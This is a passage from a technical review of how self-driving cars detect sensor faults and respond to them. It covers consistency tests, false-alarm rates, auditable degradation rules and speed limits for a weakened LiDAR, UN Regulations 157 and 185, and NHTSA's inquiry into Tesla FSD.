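simultaneous faults with certainty. For a camera and a LiDAR this is 0.5, so they can't identify even one. With radar as a third sensor, the limit is one. If the LiDAR disagrees with both the camera and the radar, and those two agree, the LiDAR is at fault, provided that only one sensor has failed. In fog, the camera and the LiDAR may both fail, and the proviso no longer holds.

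Adding sensors makes it easier to detect a failed one by voting only if the sensors measure the same things. Harder and colleagues rejected voting for a racing car with six cameras, four radars and three LiDARs because there were too few sensors to reach a consensus, probably because sensors of the same kind mostly point in different directions.

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo in a simulator, where they compared the obstacles found by the camera, LiDAR and radar branches. The calculations typically took less than 5 milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios the monitors gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident. Antonante and colleagues also proved that combining tests from several frames never reduces the number of identifiable faults and may increase it.

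The car's own movements can also help reveal a sensor fault. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts what the perception system would output under each possible fault, and uses the robot's control inputs to tell the faults apart. For instance, a frozen camera and a working one may produce almost the same image while a car is parked, but their images will differ once the car starts to turn.

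### Agreement with the previous estimate

Software that tracks objects already predicts where each one should be in the next frame. A Kalman filter, the standard method, also calculates how uncertain that prediction is. The difference between measurement and prediction is called the innovation, and the test has the same form as before:

D = (measurement − prediction)² / (expected variance of the difference)

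If the filter predicts a car at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the LiDAR reports 35 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, D is 96. The LiDAR return could be false, or another vehicle may have just cut in. Software that discards every surprising measurement would discard the ones that matter most for braking, so a failed test is a reason to look for confirmation.

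Errors that grow slowly pass the test. If a fault adds another centimetre to a measured distance in every frame, the filter treats the drift as a speed difference of 0.1 metres per second and follows it. After ten seconds the estimate is off by a metre, although no single innovation was large enough to fail the test. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a moving average of D for each sensor to detect slow degradation. This works if the errors become larger or noisier than expected, but not if the filter absorbs them completely.

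A tracking filter also comes to accept false returns that persist. When a mirror image of a car first appears, it matches none of the filter's predictions. If it stays for a few frames and moves plausibly, the filter starts to track it, and later false returns then match the filter's predictions.

The moving average has to include the measurements that the filter rejects. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that accepted innovations do not follow the usual statistics. For a single distance, D should average 1 in a healthy system, but the accepted values average 0.92 with a 99% limit and only 0.76 with a 95% limit. If sensor wear doubles the variance of the innovations, the average over all measurements rises to 2, but the average over those accepted under the 99% limit only to about 1.4.

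These limits also assume that the filter's uncertainty estimate is correct. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) trained a network to correct a Kalman filter's estimates and uncertainties. In 1,500 simulated runs of a simple vehicle, its 99% limit covered 99.12% of clean cases. The faults it then had to reject were direction errors of 9 to 11 times the normal size, or roughly 15 to 19 degrees, which are much easier to detect than a LiDAR misaligned by two degrees.

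### False alarms and delay

At ten frames per second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames per hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per frame produces 36 false alarms an hour. If the car slowed down each time, passengers would be unlikely to accept it, and drivers behind might not expect it.

A common remedy for false alarms is to require several positive frames in a row, but this helps less when the cause lasts for many frames, as a low sun or a wet road does. If frames were independent, three consecutive false alarms would have a probability of 0.001³ and occur about once in 28,000 hours. Suppose instead that after one false alarm, the next frame also produces one with a probability of 80%. The 36 false frames per hour then form about seven episodes, 64% of which last at least three frames, so the car still has between four and five false alarms per hour.

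Waiting for three frames also delays a real alarm by up to 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second covers 9 metres. The delay is longer for an intermittent fault, such as a loose connector. If the monitor recognises the fault in only 70% of frames, it needs 6.4 frames on average to detect it three times in a row, and the car travels 19 metres in that time.

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses intermediate states between healthy and faulty. A healthy robot becomes suspect after a set number of consecutive positive samples, and a suspect robot becomes faulty after a larger number. It returns towards healthy only after a run of negative samples, which keeps the label from switching back and forth. The monitor also stops declaring new faults when its estimate is too uncertain. In a car, the suspect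 state could justify a mild precaution before the fault is certain.

### RACF: disagreement as a trigger for correction

Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, built a consistency test into a small car that brakes for stop signs. A depth camera measures the distance to the sign, and a LiDAR checks it. After converting the LiDAR distance ℓ to the camera's scale, the software computes

w = clip((|d − ℓ| − τ_low) / (τ_high − τ_low), 0, 1)^γ

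output = (1 − w) d + w d_rep

Here d is the camera distance, d_rep is a repaired distance, and τ_low and τ_high are thresholds. The clip function limits the result to between 0 and 1, and γ sets how steeply w rises. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 metres and γ = 1, w is 0.5 when the camera measures 2.0 metres and the LiDAR measures 1.7 metres. If the repaired distance is 1.76 metres, the output is then 1.88 metres. When the camera and LiDAR distances differ by less than 0.1 metres, the output is the camera distance.

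The repaired distance comes mostly from the camera's own history. A general forecasting network extrapolates the recent distances, and a small trained part with 921 parameters uses this forecast to correct the current measurement.

Attempts to predict one sensor's distance reading from the other's gave large, unstable errors, so Tsai and colleagues did not substitute the LiDAR distance. The two sensors view the object differently, its position in the data is noisy, and the car's LiDAR scans only a single plane, with few returns. The LiDAR distance can still reveal a large disagreement between the sensors, even if it is too inaccurate to use for braking.

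The RACF experiments used 67,821 samples recorded on an indoor track with the QCar 2, a small research car, at 1 to 2 metres per second. The camera distances were then corrupted. Under strong corruption, the typical error was 0.60 metres for the LiDAR, 0.50 for the forecast alone, 0.45 for a Kalman filter and 0.32 for RACF. But the reference was the uncorrupted camera distance, so any constant difference between the sensors counted as a LiDAR error.

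In live trials, a patch overlaid on the sign in the camera image kept the detector from recognising the sign. The car stopped correctly at 30 of 30 signs without the patch, 5 of 30 with it, and 24 of 30 with the patch and RACF. (The trials are described as ten runs with two stops each, which would give 20 stops per condition, not 30.) Most of the remaining failures occurred when the patch stayed for three seconds, longer than the forecast could cover. Each cycle took 49 milliseconds on a separate server, which was used because the car's computer was too slow.

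The gate treats any disagreement between the sensors as a camera error, so it can't identify which sensor is wrong. The experiments corrupted only the camera. If the LiDAR were wrong, the software would start to alter a good camera distance. It also sets w to 1 whenever LiDAR data is missing, so it relies entirely on the repaired distance. This is harmless only if the correction leaves clean measurements unchanged, as Tsai and colleagues trained it to do.

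### Learned fault detectors

Engineers can train a network to recognise abnormal sensor data instead of setting a limit for each symptom. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a ground robot in smoke-filled tunnels. It describes each LiDAR scan with twelve numbers, including the number of returns, their density and brightness, the age of the data, and the distance between the positions estimated from LiDAR and from radar.

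A network learns to compress and reconstruct sequences of 100 healthy LiDAR scans. It reconstructs unfamiliar sequences poorly, so it can detect faults without training on examples of them. When the reconstruction error, averaged over the last 50 estimates, exceeds the 99th percentile of errors on healthy scans, the robot switches from LiDAR to radar to determine its position.

In one smoke run, the full version switched 52 seconds before the LiDAR data stopped arriving. Versions with a group of inputs or a rule removed switched 5 to 56 seconds before. The version without return counts and densities switched only 5 seconds before, so these simple measures contributed most to the early warning. After the LiDAR failed, the position estimate based on it drifted by about 18 kilometres.

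The network can't detect a complete stall, because it runs only when a new scan arrives. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore added an explicit rule that switches to radar once the data is more than 1.5 seconds old.

The paper doesn't report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The robot never switched unnecessarily in two clear-air runs, but one followed the same path as the training data. The lead times aren't detection delays, since nobody recorded when the smoke first made the LiDAR unreliable. The design would also be slow for a road car, because 50 estimates at five scans per second span ten seconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres.

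Other studies report how well a detector separates healthy from faulty data, usually as an AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sample gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On simulated faults, *STARNet* (2023) reached 0.966 for heavy LiDAR crosstalk and 0.994 for interference between sensors. An AUROC doesn't include an alarm threshold, so it doesn't show the number of false alarms per hour or how long detection takes.

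*Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) describes a network trained to detect and correct faults in industrial data from several kinds of sensor, and reports improved detection accuracy on three datasets. A detector that is highly accurate in a test can still raise many false alarms on the road. Suppose half the samples in a test are faulty, a detector finds 84% of them, and 99.7% of its alarms are correct. It then raises a false alarm on about 0.25% of the healthy samples, which would be about 90 per hour at ten frames per second.

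A monitor can also look for the consequences of a fault. TRIM, by Yatbaz and colleagues, uses CenterPoint's internal activity over several frames to predict whether the detector has missed a road user within 50 metres ahead. Its AUROC on nuScenes is 0.704, against 0.686 with a single frame. When set to catch 80% of the frames with a miss, it also flags 50% of the frames without one, and at 95% it flags 76%. Only 15% of frames contain a miss, so nearly four in five alarms at the 80% setting are false. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight supporting signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

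### A useful ranking without a safe threshold

Ma and Yan (2026), in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, examined whether a car can detect when a correction to its sensor alignment is reliable. In recorded drives from the Argoverse 2 dataset, they shifted the assumed position of the camera relative to the LiDAR. Software then tried to restore the alignment by matching depth edges in the point cloud to edges in the image.

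For large shifts, combining 20 frames reduced the rotation error by 2.5 degrees on average but increased the position error by 18 centimetres. The software also gave each correction a confidence score, which had an AUROC of 0.879 for separating corrections that reduced the rotation error from the others when shifts were large. A second score, based on how closely repeated solutions from different starting points agreed, had an AUROC of 0.814 for small shifts and 0.757 for large ones.

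Even so, Ma and Yan found no threshold that accepted some corrections and kept the risk of harmful ones acceptably low. In a separate set of 15 drives, only 90 of 2,748 proposed corrections were helpful. A threshold that accepted half of the helpful corrections and just 5% of the rest would let through 45 helpful corrections and 133 unhelpful ones. The same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare faults.

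Pooling easy and hard cases can also make a score look better than it is. When Ma and Yan pooled small and large shifts for the single-frame method, its AUROC was 0.753, above their target of 0.70. Within the two groups, it was only 0.512 and 0.649. The score mostly reflected the size of the shift, not whether a particular correction would help.

In 15 further drives, the typical position error in the car's estimated path was 7.5 metres with the shifted alignment left uncorrected and 4.5 metres with the true alignment. Accepting every correction raised the error to 20.5 metres. The guarded version accepted none, so its error stayed at 7.5 metres.

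## Explicit rules for sensor use and for driving with less depth

A fault alarm is useful only if the car responds to it. In the LiDAR fault list described earlier, a sensor with more than 30% of its window blocked sends a warning but still marks its points as valid, so the engineers of the driving system have to build in a response. They can train a network to choose the response or write an explicit rule.

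### What makes a rule auditable

An auditable rule has named inputs with units, numeric thresholds, and a finite list of outcomes. The car also has to log enough for an investigator to replay each decision, and engineers need a test for every branch. "Slow down if the LiDAR seems unreliable" is not auditable because nobody could check afterwards whether a car had followed it.

The choice of inputs to a rule matters most. The age of the newest point cloud and the number of returns in a sector are better inputs than a "LiDAR confidence" produced by a neural network, because anyone can recompute them from the recording. A rule that switches to the cameras when that confidence falls below 0.6 has a clear threshold, but an auditor can't easily establish why the confidence was 0.7 on the day of a crash.

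The log needs to include the input values, the rule version and any counters. If a rule waits for three bad frames in a row and the log omits the count, a replay that starts mid-drive may give a different result from the one in the car.

Tests should cover values just below, at and just above each threshold, as well as a missing value. Suppose q is the share of expected returns that arrive, and the car should slow down when q is below 0.7. If q is missing and stored as NaN, "q < 0.7" is false, so the car would not slow down. Writing the rule as "not (q ≥ 0.7)" makes the car slow down in that case too.

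An auditable rule can still be a bad one. The 30% limit for a blocked window is perfectly clear, but it is too lenient.

### From usable range to a speed limit

The most useful thing a rule can do with a weakened LiDAR is to reduce the car's speed. Take the usable range R as the distance within which the car can reliably detect a stationary obstacle. With a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, a car at speed v needs

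R = vt + v² / (2a)

to stop. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aR)

With 60 metres of usable range, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the limit is −2.5 + √606.25, or about 22 metres per second (80 km/h). The table applies the formula to the LiDAR ranges calculated earlier.

| Conditions | Usable range | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, target with 10% reflectivity | 200 m | 42 m/s (152 km/h) |
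| Clear air, target with 2% reflectivity | 89 m | 27 m/s (99 km/h) |
| Fog with 100 m visibility, 10% target | 41 m | 18 m/s (64 km/h) |
| The same fog, 2% target | 29 m | 15 m/s (53 km/h) |

A rule that sets a car's speed from its LiDAR's range has to state which target that range assumes. A car that drives at 152 km/h because its LiDAR has a range of 200 metres can't stop in time for a very dark object that the LiDAR first detects at 89 metres.

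The braking deceleration and reaction time also need to be chosen carefully. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit for a usable range of 60 metres falls from 22 to 17.5 metres per second. If the detector waits three frames before it confirms an obstacle, the reaction time rises to 0.8 seconds and the limit is 20.8 metres per second. On a narrow road, an oncoming car needs room to stop too. If each car gets half of the 60 metres, the limit is 15 metres per second. A longer usable range does not help when a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead.

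### A rule set for one LiDAR

The following rules are for a driverless car with a forward LiDAR that delivers ten frames per second. Their inputs are q, taken from the forward sector with the lowest share of expected returns, and the age of the newest point cloud, counted from the time of measurement. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real car would need measured ones.

| State | The car drops to this state when | It climbs back to this state when | Use of the LiDAR | Driving |
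|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | q is at least 0.85 and age at most 0.15 s for 50 frames in a row | Fuse valid returns with the cameras | Assume 150 m of range, at most 36 m/s |
| Degraded | q is below 0.70 for 3 frames in a row, or age exceeds 0.25 s | The car has stopped, and q is at least 0.50 and age at most 0.15 s for 100 frames in a row | Fuse valid returns, treat silent directions as unknown | Assume 60 m of range, slow to 22 m/s at 4 m/s², no lane changes |
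| Lost | q is below 0.30 for 3 frames in a row, or age exceeds 0.5 s | – | Exclude the LiDAR, detect objects with cameras only | Brake at 4 m/s² to a stop |

An undefined q counts as zero. If the conditions for two states both hold, the worse state applies. A timer checks the age, so this check still works when the LiDAR stalls.

The thresholds for dropping and recovering are set apart, which is called hysteresis. With a single threshold of 0.70, a dirty window that let q vary between 0.68 and 0.72 could make the car slow down and speed up repeatedly. Recovery also takes longer than the drop, because mistakenly returning to full speed is more dangerous than a few seconds of unnecessary caution.

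Each of the two inputs can cause three downward changes (normal to degraded, normal to lost, degraded to lost), and there are two upward changes in total, so eight tests cover every transition. Testers then add tests for boundary and undefined values.

Now suppose that mud hits the sensor window at 30 metres per second, and that a cable fails 20 seconds later.

| Time | Event | State | Response |
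|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Mud hits the window, q falls from 0.95 to 0.55 | Normal | None yet |
| 0.3 s | Third frame with a low q | Degraded | Car starts to brake |
| 2.3 s | Speed reaches 22 m/s | Degraded | Car holds this speed |
| 10.0 s | A washer clears some mud, q rises to 0.75 | Degraded | None, because q is below 0.85 |
| 20.0 s | The cable fails just after a last point cloud | Degraded | None yet |
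| 20.5 s | Age passes 0.5 s | Lost | Software excludes the LiDAR, car brakes |
| 26.0 s | Speed reaches zero | Lost | Car stays put |

For the first 2.3 seconds, the car drives faster than 60 metres of range allows. It covers 9 metres before it brakes and 52 metres while slowing down. The LiDAR had measured 150 metres of road before the mud hit, so the car has data on stationary objects on that stretch. It may not detect a person who walks onto the road after the mud hit.

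The second half of the trace shows a mistake in the rules. After the last point cloud, the car travels 11 metres before it reacts and another 60.5 while braking, so it stops about 12 metres beyond the 60-metre range it was relying on. The speed limit of 22 m/s assumed braking at 5 m/s², but in the lost state the car brakes at only 4 m/s². Lowering the limit to 20 m/s fixes this, since the car then travels 10 metres before it reacts and 50 while braking. Anyone can find such an error before the car is built by checking the arithmetic in the table, which is probably the best argument for writing rules down.

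The rules still depend on a trained network. A rule that excludes the LiDAR works only if the camera path can detect objects alone, which an unprotected BEVFusion cannot do, and only if the software represents the missing LiDAR input the same way as in training.

### Checking validity before weighting

In the normal and degraded states, the software has to combine distances from both sensors. The 1/s² weights from the earlier distance example give the standard rule for this, inverse-variance weighting:

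z = (z_C / s_C² + z_L / s_L²) / (1 / s_C² + 1 / s_L²)

s = 1 / √(1 / s_C² + 1 / s_L²)

Here z_C and z_L are the camera and LiDAR distances, s_C and s_L are their standard deviations, and s is the standard deviation of the combined estimate. The rule minimises the variance of that estimate. If the camera has weight w and the LiDAR 1 − w, the variance is w²s_C² + (1 − w)²s_L², which is smallest when w = s_L² / (s_C² + s_L²).

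Its weak point is that s_L usually describes a working sensor. Suppose the camera puts a car at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The LiDAR has failed and reports 0 metres, and the software still assumes its usual 0.1 metres. The camera's weight is then 1/16 = 0.0625 and the LiDAR's 1/0.01 = 100, so

z = (0.0625 × 40 + 100 × 0) / 100.0625 = 0.025 metres

The fused estimate puts the car 2.5 centimetres from the sensor, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A planner could reasonably treat this estimate as reliable and brake as hard as possible. If the software instead stores missing returns as the maximum range of 200 metres, the estimate is 199.9 metres. This error is worse because the car ahead appears too far away to matter.

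Before any weighting, the rule should therefore check that the distance is a finite number strictly between the sensor's minimum and maximum range, that it is recent, and that the sensor hasn't flagged it. In both cases above, the LiDAR value fails the range check, so the rule uses the camera's estimate of 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 4 metres.

A false return from a mirror passes all these checks and may make the two sensors disagree. Averaging their readings is then a poor response. If two equally precise sensors reported 25 and 45 metres, the average would place an object at 35 metres, where neither sensor detected one. For braking, a cautious rule uses the nearer distance until later frames resolve the disagreement.

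The formula also understates the error when the errors in both estimates have a common cause. Combining two sensors that each have a standard deviation of 1 metre gives a standard deviation of 0.71 metres if their errors are independent, but still 1 metre if their errors are identical. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes how similar overconfidence can affect the planner. In its example, a camera and a LiDAR have drifted one degree out of alignment, so the software matches a road user in the image to the wrong LiDAR points, and the tracker reports a small uncertainty for the result. The planner then accepts a gap in traffic that is riskier than its safety margin permits.

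### Either sensor, or both

Software that compares finished detections needs a voting rule. Suppose the camera misses 5% of obstacles and the LiDAR 1%, independently of each other. If a detection by either sensor suffices, the car misses an obstacle only when both do:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

If both must agree, it misses an obstacle whenever at least one of them does:

1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.0595, or about 6%

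When the LiDAR dies, the first rule misses 5% and the second misses everything.

The first rule causes more false alarms. If the camera falsely detects an obstacle in 1% of frames and the LiDAR in 0.1%, then at ten frames per second "either suffices" gives almost 400 false frames per hour, while "both must agree" gives about one every three hours. A practical compromise is to let either sensor trigger a mild response, such as easing off the accelerator, and to require agreement or detection in several consecutive frames for hard braking. If a sensor is lost, the rule must no longer require its agreement.

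In practice, cameras and LiDAR often miss the same objects. In the nuScenes comparison by Cao and colleagues, the camera detector missed 53.6% of the labelled objects and the LiDAR detector missed 39.8%. If these misses were independent, 21% of the objects would have been missed by both detectors, but 31% were, presumably because small, distant or half-hidden objects are hard for any sensor to detect. In the example above, if the camera also missed every obstacle that the LiDAR misses, the "either suffices" rule would miss 1% of obstacles instead of 0.05%.

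A third sensor allows a two-out-of-three vote, in which at least two sensors must detect an obstacle. If the third sensor is a radar that misses 10% of obstacles, this vote misses 0.64%, assuming independent errors. If the LiDAR fails and the rule stays the same, the camera and the radar must both detect the obstacle, and the miss rate rises to 14.5%. Accepting a detection from either one lowers the miss rate to 0.5% but causes more false alarms. The voting rule should therefore depend on the sensor state, as the speed limit does.

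If a detection by either sensor is enough to mark an obstacle, the car must treat a place as free only when both sensors measure it as empty. Missing data from a failed LiDAR must not count as evidence of free space, so the rule needs a third value, "unknown", for directions without a valid measurement.

### The minimal risk condition

If the car can't continue safely, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is as unlikely as the circumstances allow. The car is usually stopped with its hazard lights on. Getting to that state is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. New UN texts call the state a mitigated risk condition. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the car could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway before stopping, or drive to the nearest parking spot.

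Choosing among them means weighing the danger of stopping in traffic against the danger of driving on with fewer sensors. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in its lane within 5 seconds and 50 metres, but other drivers may then run into it. If the next exit is a kilometre away, the car has to drive for 67 seconds at 15 m/s with whatever sensors remain. Stopping on a shoulder is usually a good compromise, but getting there may require a lane change, for which the car needs depth data to the side and rear.

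The fallback must also work when the main computer fails. *A Sensor-Centric Survey* describes a common arrangement in which the monitoring and the minimal risk controller run on a separate small processor, so they keep working if the perception network stalls.

### What regulations and standards require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The system drives at up to 130 km/h, and a driver must be ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes a later supplement that mainly changed terminology and the limits on lane changes.

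Regulation 157 ties speed to sensing much as the formula above does. The manufacturer has to base the top speed on the forward detection range, allowing for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. While driving, the system must determine its maximum speed from the current weather and the current capability of its sensors, and at that speed it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the system would need 148 metres of range at 130 km/h. The car must also continuously check for failures and check its actual detection range. One example in the regulation is checking, after each start, that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range.

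When the car changes lanes, a specific rule covers the absence of a detection. If the system detects no vehicle approaching in the target lane, it must assume that one is just beyond view, at the limit of the rear sensors' actual range. The assumed vehicle travels at the speed limit plus 30 km/h, or at 160 km/h if that is lower. It must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins, to stay one second of the car's own travel behind it. For a car at 100 km/h where the limit is 130, this works out at

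16.7 × 0.4 + 16.7² / (2 × 3) + 27.8 × 1 ≈ 81 metres

The car is allowed to change lanes when its rear sensor has a range of 100 metres, but not when dirt cuts that range to 60 metres. Missing data never counts as an empty lane, and the rule automatically restricts lane changes more as the sensor degrades.

The system must immediately ask the driver to take over if a failure prevents it from meeting the regulation. A driver who doesn't respond has at least ten seconds before the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, during which it aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The manoeuvre may begin at once after a severe failure, but the loss of a single sensor counts as severe only if something else also threatens safe operation. A car that loses its LiDAR at 130 km/h may therefore have to drive for ten seconds and then brake for nine, covering about 520 metres on its remaining sensors. It may slow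 down during the first ten seconds, which would shorten this distance considerably.

The rule set above makes the car brake at once because there is no driver to ask to take over. Its conditions for resuming are also more lenient than those in Regulation 157, under which the car can't move off again without manual input and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle.

The new UN Regulation 185 covers cars without a driver. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first global ones for fully autonomous driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the UN regulations adopted in March 2026 were due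 to take effect on 20 October. With a similar delay, Regulation 185 would take effect in early 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under Regulation 185.

Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests. It depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, according to a co-chair of the working group in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough. According to the draft guidance, the regulation specifies when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should do so or where it should end up.

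Manufacturers must report cases in which a car needed to reach this condition and failed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering association SAE pointed out that this duty doesn't cover a car that stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. A car that lost its LiDAR and stopped just past a blind bend might therefore go unreported.

China's national standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about where to stop. If a car can ask a person to take over and that person doesn't, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. It must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside, or at least in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

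Two technical standards address the safety argument behind such rules. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey*, ISO/PAS 8800 extends existing safety standards to the less predictable risks of machine learning in vehicles, and UL 4600 treats the safety of a car without human supervision as a case to be argued from evidence. The survey concludes that these standards, together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, call for traceable arguments backed by monitoring and tests in many scenarios. A manufacturer could use a table of sensor states, with its logs and branch tests, as part of that evidence, but would still have to justify the thresholds.

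### Obscured cameras at Waymo and Tesla

Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, LiDAR and radar. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reports a talk in which co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov described a tree branch getting caught in a car's wipers and obscuring a camera lens. He said the car drove itself back to its depot using its other sensors.

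Waymo's account is a single anecdote from a company arguing for its own design, and it omits the speed, the length of the trip and whether explicit rules made the decision. It is consistent with the benchmarks, in which fusion detectors lose far less performance without cameras than without LiDAR. The car kept its depth sensors, so the anecdote provides little evidence about driving with cameras but without depth sensors.

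Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone, with no LiDAR or radar as a fallback, and the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has been investigating since October 2024 whether that software works.

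On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that updated detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA adds that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

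NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), addressed to Tesla and dated 2 July 2026, comes close to a checklist for an auditable rule. The agency asks which conditions and which confidence threshold trigger each alert. It requests the time from when an obstruction comes into view to its recognition, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD hands over control. It also requests counts of correct and false detections, and material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Finally, it asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

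Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about alert thresholds and "Radar Saves Us". The inquiry still appears to be open, and NHTSA has not announced a recall over the alleged defect.

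## Learned weighting and explicit rules compared

Few experiments test a learned weight and a hand-written rule in the same detector. The most direct one uses Grace-BEV, whose learned gate, TrustGate, sets a coefficient α that mixes two camera maps, one built with LiDAR guidance (A) and one without (B).

### Hand-written formulas in place of a learned gate

Zhang and colleagues took the trained detector, replaced α with other policies and left the rest of the network as it was. Three of the policies are formulas that each use one statistic z of the point cloud: the number of returns, the number of returns per occupied BEV cell, or the share of 5-degree directions that contain a return. All three have the form

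α = sigmoid(4 × [(z − z₁₀) / (z₅₀ − z₁₀) − 0.5])

where z₁₀ and z₅₀ are the 10th percentile and the median of that statistic in undamaged training data. A frame at the median gets an α of 0.88, and one at the 10th percentile gets 0.12. The table gives the mAP under five faults.

| Policy | No LiDAR | No cameras | 4 LiDAR beams | 120° LiDAR view | Half of objects without returns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
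| Always map A | 0.0 | 61.2 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 19.4 |
| Always map B | 31.6 | 49.8 | 32.6 | 38.0 | 43.3 | 39.1 |
| α fixed at 0.5 | 24.1 | 51.6 | 25.6 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 35.5 |
| Number of returns | 29.1 | 58.9 | 44.8 | 36.6 | 53.8 | 44.6 |
| Returns per cell | 29.4 | 59.4 | 45.3 | 37.0 | 54.2 | 45.1 |
| Directions covered | 28.9 | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.4 | 53.5 | 44.6 |
| TrustGate | 32.8 | 63.6 | 46.9 | 41.1 | 59.9 | 48.9 |

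When LiDAR input is missing, simply switching to map B achieves 96% of TrustGate's mAP. The switch is further behind on NDS, at 35.3 against TrustGate's 39.9, mostly because its boxes are less accurate.

Under partial damage, even a switch that always picked the better map for each fault would average 41.3, below all three formulas. When half of the objects have lost their returns, mixing the maps works much better than using either alone, and TrustGate beats the best formula by 5.7 points.

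This comparison favours TrustGate, because the rest of the detector was trained together with it. Without cameras, TrustGate leads the formulas by 4.2 points, even though they all use only LiDAR data, which is intact when the cameras fail and so contains no information about the fault. The later layers have probably adapted to the values of α that TrustGate produces and work less well with others. An advantage of this size could explain TrustGate's entire average lead of 3.8 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report the formulas' scores on complete data, which would help to check this.

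The formulas also have questionable thresholds. They give one undamaged frame in ten an α of 0.12 or less, perhaps only because the car is on an open road with few surfaces nearby. TrustGate's average α on undamaged data is 0.81. Training adjusted TrustGate to improve detection, whereas the researchers fixed the formulas in advance. Grace-BEV's second gate is learned in every row, so no row describes a system that relies on rules alone.

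A fairer test would train a separate detector around each formula. This is feasible, since Zhang and colleagues trained five versions of the fusion step separately under matched conditions. Those versions scored between 27.1 and 32.8 without LiDAR.

Some of the numbers are also hard to explain, including the gap described earlier between the learned α and a fixed 0.5 without LiDAR. Even if the learned α varied from frame to frame, its average of 0.49 would still give about half the total weight to map A, which scores 0.0 by itself.

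The formulas have a similar problem. For an empty point cloud, z is zero, so α can't exceed 0.12. If z₁₀ is at least half of z₅₀, α is below 0.003, so the detector effectively uses map B. The formulas should then score about 31.6, but they score about 29. The published description may leave out a step. I would not draw strong conclusions from differences of a few points in this table until someone has reproduced the results.

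 The gap of 5.7 points under object loss is the safest evidence for the learned gate.

### Choosing branches by driving context

*HydraFusion* (Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque, 2022) compares ways of choosing which parts of a detector to run. Its detector has seven branches. Four use a single sensor (left camera, right camera, LiDAR or radar) and three combine sensors. For every frame, a gate ranks the branches, the k highest-ranked branches run, and the software merges their bounding boxes.

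The rule-based gate distinguishes seven contexts: city, motorway, junction, rural, snow, fog and night. For each context, the researchers wrote a fixed ranking of the branches from what they knew about the sensors. The learned gates predict each branch's error from the sensor features. As a reference, the researchers also ranked the branches by their actual error, which wouldn't be available to a car on the road. They ran the tests on RADIATE, a dataset with a lot of bad weather, and scored 2D boxes, so the mAP isn't comparable with nuScenes results.

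| Gate | 1 branch | 3 branches | 5 branches | All 7 |
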